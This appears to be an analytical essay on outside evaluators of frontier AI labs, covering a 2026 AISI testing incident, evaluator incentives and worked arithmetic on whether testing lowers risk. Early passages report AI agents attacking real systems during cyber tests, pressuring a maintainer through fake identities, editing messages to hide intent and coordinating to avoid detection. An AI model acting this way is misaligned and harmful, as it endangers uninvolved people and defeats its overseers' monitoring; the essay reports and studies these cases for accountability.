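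Some evaluations have put outsiders at risk. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet during tests of hacking ability run by the UK's AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The technical paper, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges.

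In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade a project's volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that it used fake online identities to pressure the maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, when challenged, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

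The institute only noticed because its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute then tightened internet access, added monitoring that can stop an agent in real time, and began to redesign its tests so that safety doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The changes are sensible, but a body whose job is to anticipate dangerous behaviour might have made them earlier. It had already found in April that an agent in one of its test environments could work out which organisation was running the test, despite staff efforts to prevent it.

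The institute published an account of the incident within about two weeks, including figures that embarrassed it. In October it published studies of its security and of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Evaluators who ask labs to be open about failures should be equally open about their own, as the institute was in this case.

Commercial testers have had similar accidents. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, a private security tester also reported models exploiting real systems on the internet. ITPro has named Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's incidents included a malicious package from Mythos 5 that ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

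The evaluator and the labs share responsibility in such cases. Irregular built the test environment, but the labs chose the tester and supplied models that kept going after they had left that environment. Anthropic's letter to Congress called the whole episode a misconfiguration. That puts too much of the blame on the test, because a well-behaved model would have stopped once it detected that it had reached a real company.

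The accidents also make it harder to see evaluators as outside critics. In its report on Astra, Irregular thanked OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security", as reflected in the depth of testing OpenAI had allowed. The thanks may have been sincere and even deserved, but when a test goes wrong, the tester and the lab both have reasons to play it down, and the people whose systems the model entered never agreed to take part.

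## What labs would do without outside scrutiny

Evaluators usually defend their work by saying that the labs would build and release the same models without them. Whether that is true depends on who refuses to work with the labs and on what terms. One evaluator might refuse while the others carry on, all of them might refuse together, or all might take part only on publicly stated conditions. A lab would probably react differently in each case, so a good argument against one kind of refusal may not apply to another.

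### If one evaluator walks away

A lab can easily work around one outside group's refusal. If METR had turned down OpenAI's November agreement, OpenAI would still have had Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, and it could have offered METR's part of the work to a consulting firm such as Accenture.

Labs can already choose among many outside organisations for some kinds of testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, lists eight that helped Meta assess its model Muse Spark. They include Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio, as well as the consulting firm Deloitte, Accenture's Faculty, and Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Scale AI tested how well the model resisted harmful requests, and nothing suggests that it did this badly. But a lab that can commission tests from a company it half owns can report "external testing" in a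 system card without METR's help.

Specialised work is harder to replace. Few groups know how to test whether a model is scheming, and a newcomer would need time to learn. METR has said it doesn't want to discourage anyone from starting a rival organisation. That is good for the field, though each new rival makes it easier for a lab to do without METR.

### If they all refuse

A joint refusal by evaluators would embarrass the labs more now than two years ago, because Altman and Amodei have both publicly promised embedded assessors. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all announced that the terms were unacceptable, journalists would have a simple story, and a lab might improve its terms to end the coverage. It might instead hire consultants, or say that it had tried to find evaluators and would rely on its own staff.

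The EU's code of practice excuses developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, so a complete boycott could release labs from the duty to use one. Government bodies such as the UK institute probably wouldn't join a boycott, since ministers want to know what the models can do. Competitors who agree to turn away a customer can also get into trouble under competition law.

The period after METR's first pilots is the closest thing to a real test of this case. In 2024 a blogger who tracked the labs' safety practices wrote that METR seemed to have had no special access since those pilots in the first half of 2023, contrary to a common belief that it regularly saw new models before release. The blogger at first found only one recent example of a lab sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator, when Google DeepMind gave the UK institute minimal access. A reader then pointed out that outside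 groups had also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and could turn off its safety filters.

The labs kept releasing models throughout this period. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Someone at one lab said privately that outside evaluators were very slow, and that the lab's own staff were far better at bringing out a model's abilities. So a lab without outside evaluators would probably still test its models, but outsiders would have to take its word for the results. Dropping those evaluators would be harder to justify now than in 2024, when models were much less dangerous and few people expected outsiders to test them.

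### Developers that invite few outsiders

Some developers still release models with little or no outside testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the system card didn't mention any pre-release safety evaluations. DeepSeek may have run some and kept the results private. It said V3.2 was only slightly behind the best American models, and it published the weights, so anyone could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the model. The article says V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but compares it with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and copies still circulate although the original has been withdrawn.

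Seven independent experts graded nine developers for the July 2026 index, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows the outside testing each developer's main model received before release, and two of the six grades that make up the developer's overall score.

| Developer and model | Outside testing before release | Risk assessment | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, and the British and American government institutes | C+ | C |
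| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The UK institute | C+ | B− |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations | D+ | D− |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | D− | F |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None, by its own account | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | F | C− |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | F | D− |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | F | F |

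The four developers with named testers got the four best grades for risk assessment. But this pattern is partly circular, because three of the six factors the experts considered were forms of outside scrutiny. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth overall while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's rise may partly reflect its wider use of outside testers, so it can't also count as evidence that the testers made Meta safer.

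The grade for current harms covers benchmark scores, privacy, safety incidents and military work, among other things, and doesn't depend on outside testing. Z.ai, which commissioned no outside tests, did better than Meta, which used eight outside evaluators, and Anthropic did best with only one named tester. This doesn't show that Meta's evaluators were useless. One expert brought up Meta's record on children's safety, which nobody would expect tests for hacking or biological weapons to improve.

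xAI's case is more informative. Its system card for Grok 4.1 reported an increase in both manipulation and deception. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked a breached safety threshold to a decision about release. xAI's own tests had therefore found something worrying, and it published the result and released the model with no named evaluator to reassure anybody. It has since signed the White House accord, as SpaceXAI, so it has now promised some kind of outside assessment.

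Labs have also lowered their standards despite working with evaluators. The experts noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development. One expert thought that testing for a narrow range of dangers invites a charge of "safety-washing", because companies present their products as safer than their competitors' when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

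### Why the comparison can't isolate the evaluators' effect

A careful lab is more likely to invite outsiders, and it probably also runs more of its own tests and employs more safety researchers. If every outside evaluator closed, OpenAI would still differ from DeepSeek. The developers also differ in wealth, the laws they work under and how much they publish. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and couldn't verify the companies' claims, so a secretive developer may look more careless than it is.

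Outsiders can also test a model without an invitation if its weights are public, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. These tests come too late to affect the release, but they may influence the developer's next model.

A better study would compare releases by the same lab, some with an evaluator and some without, where the evaluator's absence had nothing to do with the model. Such cases probably exist. METR once said that it couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice to all the top labs, and someone who knew about its early work with Anthropic recalled how hard it was to keep the model available to METR while Anthropic was overhauling its systems. If labs fixed as many problems without an evaluator, the evaluators' effect would look small. But there may be only a few such cases, and researchers would need the labs' internal records to study them.

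DeepSeek's behaviour may also affect American labs, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Transformer raised the concern that a careless Chinese release would strengthen the case for American companies to take less care over safety, since dangerous models would exist regardless. Evaluators at OpenAI can do little about that pressure.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how harmful reassurance would have to be to outweigh the benefits of testing. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a lab has built a dangerous model and would release it with probability r if no outsiders took part. If evaluators do take part, they get a share c of such dangers fixed that the lab would otherwise have left alone. But their involvement also reassures people, which raises the probability of release by d. The risk is then

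without evaluators: r

with evaluators: (r + d)(1 − c)

Taking part lowers the risk if (r + d)(1 − c) < r. Dividing both sides by 1 − c and then subtracting r gives

d < r/(1 − c) − r = rc/(1 − c)

If r = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the limit is 0.08/0.9, or about 0.09. Evaluators who fix one danger in ten therefore reduce the risk unless they raise the chance of release from 80% to more than about 89%. If they raised it to 85%, the risk would be 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%, which is lower than the original 80%, but if they raised it to 95%, the risk would increase to 85.5%.

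At worst, reassurance makes the lab certain to release the model, and the risk is then 1 − c. That is no higher than r whenever r + c is at least 1. With c = 0.1, evaluators can't increase the risk in this way if the lab already had at least a 90% chance of releasing the model. Critics who believe labs release whatever they like will therefore find it hard to argue that evaluators cause the releases.

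The example also shows how one evaluator's refusal can increase the risk. Suppose reassurance adds five percentage points whoever does the testing, and the lab replaces a good evaluator with a compliant firm that fixes only 4% of dangers. The risk rises from 76.5% to 0.85 × 0.96 = 81.6%, because the lab keeps the reassurance but loses most of the repairs. If every evaluator had refused, leaving the lab with no outside testing, the risk would have been lower, at 80%.

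The value of c is unknown because the few public fixes and corrections don't show what share of dangers they represent. The value of d could also be negative, if an evaluator found something alarming enough to make the lab hesitate.

### Harm through politics

If the lab is certain to release the model (r = 1), reassurance can't make the release any more likely. Critics could still argue that it makes a law less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a binding rule that would cut the risk by 80%. Without evaluators, the risk is

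1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76

Evaluators still fix 10% of dangers, with or without the rule. If q is the chance of the rule when they take part, the risk is

0.9 × (1 − 0.8q)

Taking part lowers the risk if 0.9(1 − 0.8q) < 0.76, where q is the chance of the rule if the evaluators take part. This holds when q > 0.1944. The evaluators therefore do more good than harm unless they reduce the chance of the rule from 30% to below about 19.4%, a drop of about 10.6 percentage points.

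| Chance of the rule if evaluators take part | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| 35% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 68.4% |
| 19.4% | 76.0%, the same as without evaluators |
| 15% | 79.2% |

The limit depends heavily on how much the evaluators fix. If they fixed only 2% of dangers, a drop of about 1.9 percentage points in the chance of a good law passing would cancel the benefit. Evaluators could plausibly cause a two-point drop. A ten-point drop is less plausible, because elections, lobbying and accidents also affect whether a law passes.

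Evaluations might also raise the chance of a rule, as in the first row of the table. Two weeks after METR and Redwood reported on the Hugging Face attack, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter describing how the agents had coordinated to avoid detection. The senator's office complained in the letter that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation and allowed access to data from only one week. METR's president testified to the Senate later that month. One LessWrong commenter proposed that Congress subpoena METR to get past its confidentiality agreements, though another asked why Congress wouldn't just subpoena OpenAI.

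People who promote auditing have also supported binding law. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill on compulsory audits, which the governor signed on 6 July as SB 315. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January to develop the auditing of frontier AI. Alfour might reply, perhaps rightly, that compulsory audits fall far short of a rule that cuts the risk by 80%, and that the White House accord shows how easily politicians settle for something weaker. But although the attack on Hugging Face would have caused alarm without METR, METR's account gave senators more precise questions to ask.

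### Taking part on conditions

Evaluators can set their own conditions for working with a lab. A critic writing on LessWrong in September 2026 urged outside groups to refuse any engagement in which the lab limits the scope and the public can't find out about the limits. This condition is modest, because an evaluator could still accept a very narrow job if readers knew how narrow it was. The critic also recommended a set of requests by Oliver Habryka.

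METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would satisfy a rule that evaluators must tell readers what was out of scope. Its opening, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted, did this. Their summer trial of OpenAI's monitoring is a harder case, because they couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. A useful rule would have to cover redactions as well as scope.

Evaluators could ask for earlier access to models as well as openness. A commenter on the blogger's 2024 post suggested that if at least ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. A simple login tool could show METR when the lab changed who had access, with codenames to protect secrets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad use inside the company, while Meta reported that its outside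 tests came before broad internal use.

Another possible condition is that the lab can't see the tests. If a lab knows an evaluator's questions, it can train the next model to answer them well. MINT Lab describes a pilot in which, as Google DeepMind staff put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They thought this would matter most for cybersecurity tests and for work by government bodies.

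On 28 July METR set out which questions a thorough outside investigation of an AI incident should answer and what access this might require. The Decoder reported this as a call for independent root-cause investigations. METR's own investigation the following month couldn't cover why the behaviour arose, but METR took the job anyway. The public learned more than it would have from a refusal, though the decision also showed OpenAI that METR would accept less than it had asked for.

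Apollo's position was similar. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, evaluators and governments might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, and that this could undermine laws in Europe, California and New York. In November it accepted a pilot that it openly said was less than it needed. Public requests like Apollo's at least show lawmakers what to require, even if the evaluator then accepts less.

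### Who can afford to insist

The invented numbers from earlier can also show when it makes sense to insist. Suppose earlier access would let an evaluator fix 15% of dangers instead of 10%. If the lab refuses, it hires the compliant firm that fixes 4%. With p as the probability that the lab accepts, and the same reassurance in every case, insisting lowers the expected risk if

0.15p + 0.04(1 − p) > 0.10

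which means that p must be above about 55%. METR might reasonably be that confident after a summer in which OpenAI needed its help. A small group that a lab could replace within a week probably couldn't be, and it would also lose the income.

Even the better-known evaluators get little time with models before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous pre-release access they had given any outsider was between two and three weeks. Three weeks is 15 business days, and AEF-1 says evaluators often need 20. The institute's index credits OpenAI with strong external testing, so these terms are far from the worst in the industry.

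METR is in the best position to be the first to refuse a job over secret limits on scope, because it takes no money from the labs and people would notice its absence. If it refused publicly, a smaller group could cite that decision when a lab offered it the same terms. The smaller group would still need someone to cover its lost income, which donors could do fairly cheaply. The risk is that the lab would instead hire a consulting firm that doesn't know other evaluators reject secret limits.

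The labs' bargaining position also depends on how the public responds to disclosure. The critic who proposed the condition on scope admitted that public pressure can make labs more secretive, especially if it falls mainly on those that disclose the most. The critic gave only a 10% chance that any frontier lab would give up approval rights over evaluators' publications within a year. A few weeks later, Anthropic came fairly close to doing so, at least for evaluators it had already worked with.

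Laws could give evaluators more power. From January 2028, SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year. The auditor will be entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and its fee can't depend on the result. A lab that dislikes an auditor's terms won't be able to skip the audit, but it will still choose the auditor. The audit will check only whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few technical experts, so much of the new work may go to firms with no history of making demands of AI labs.
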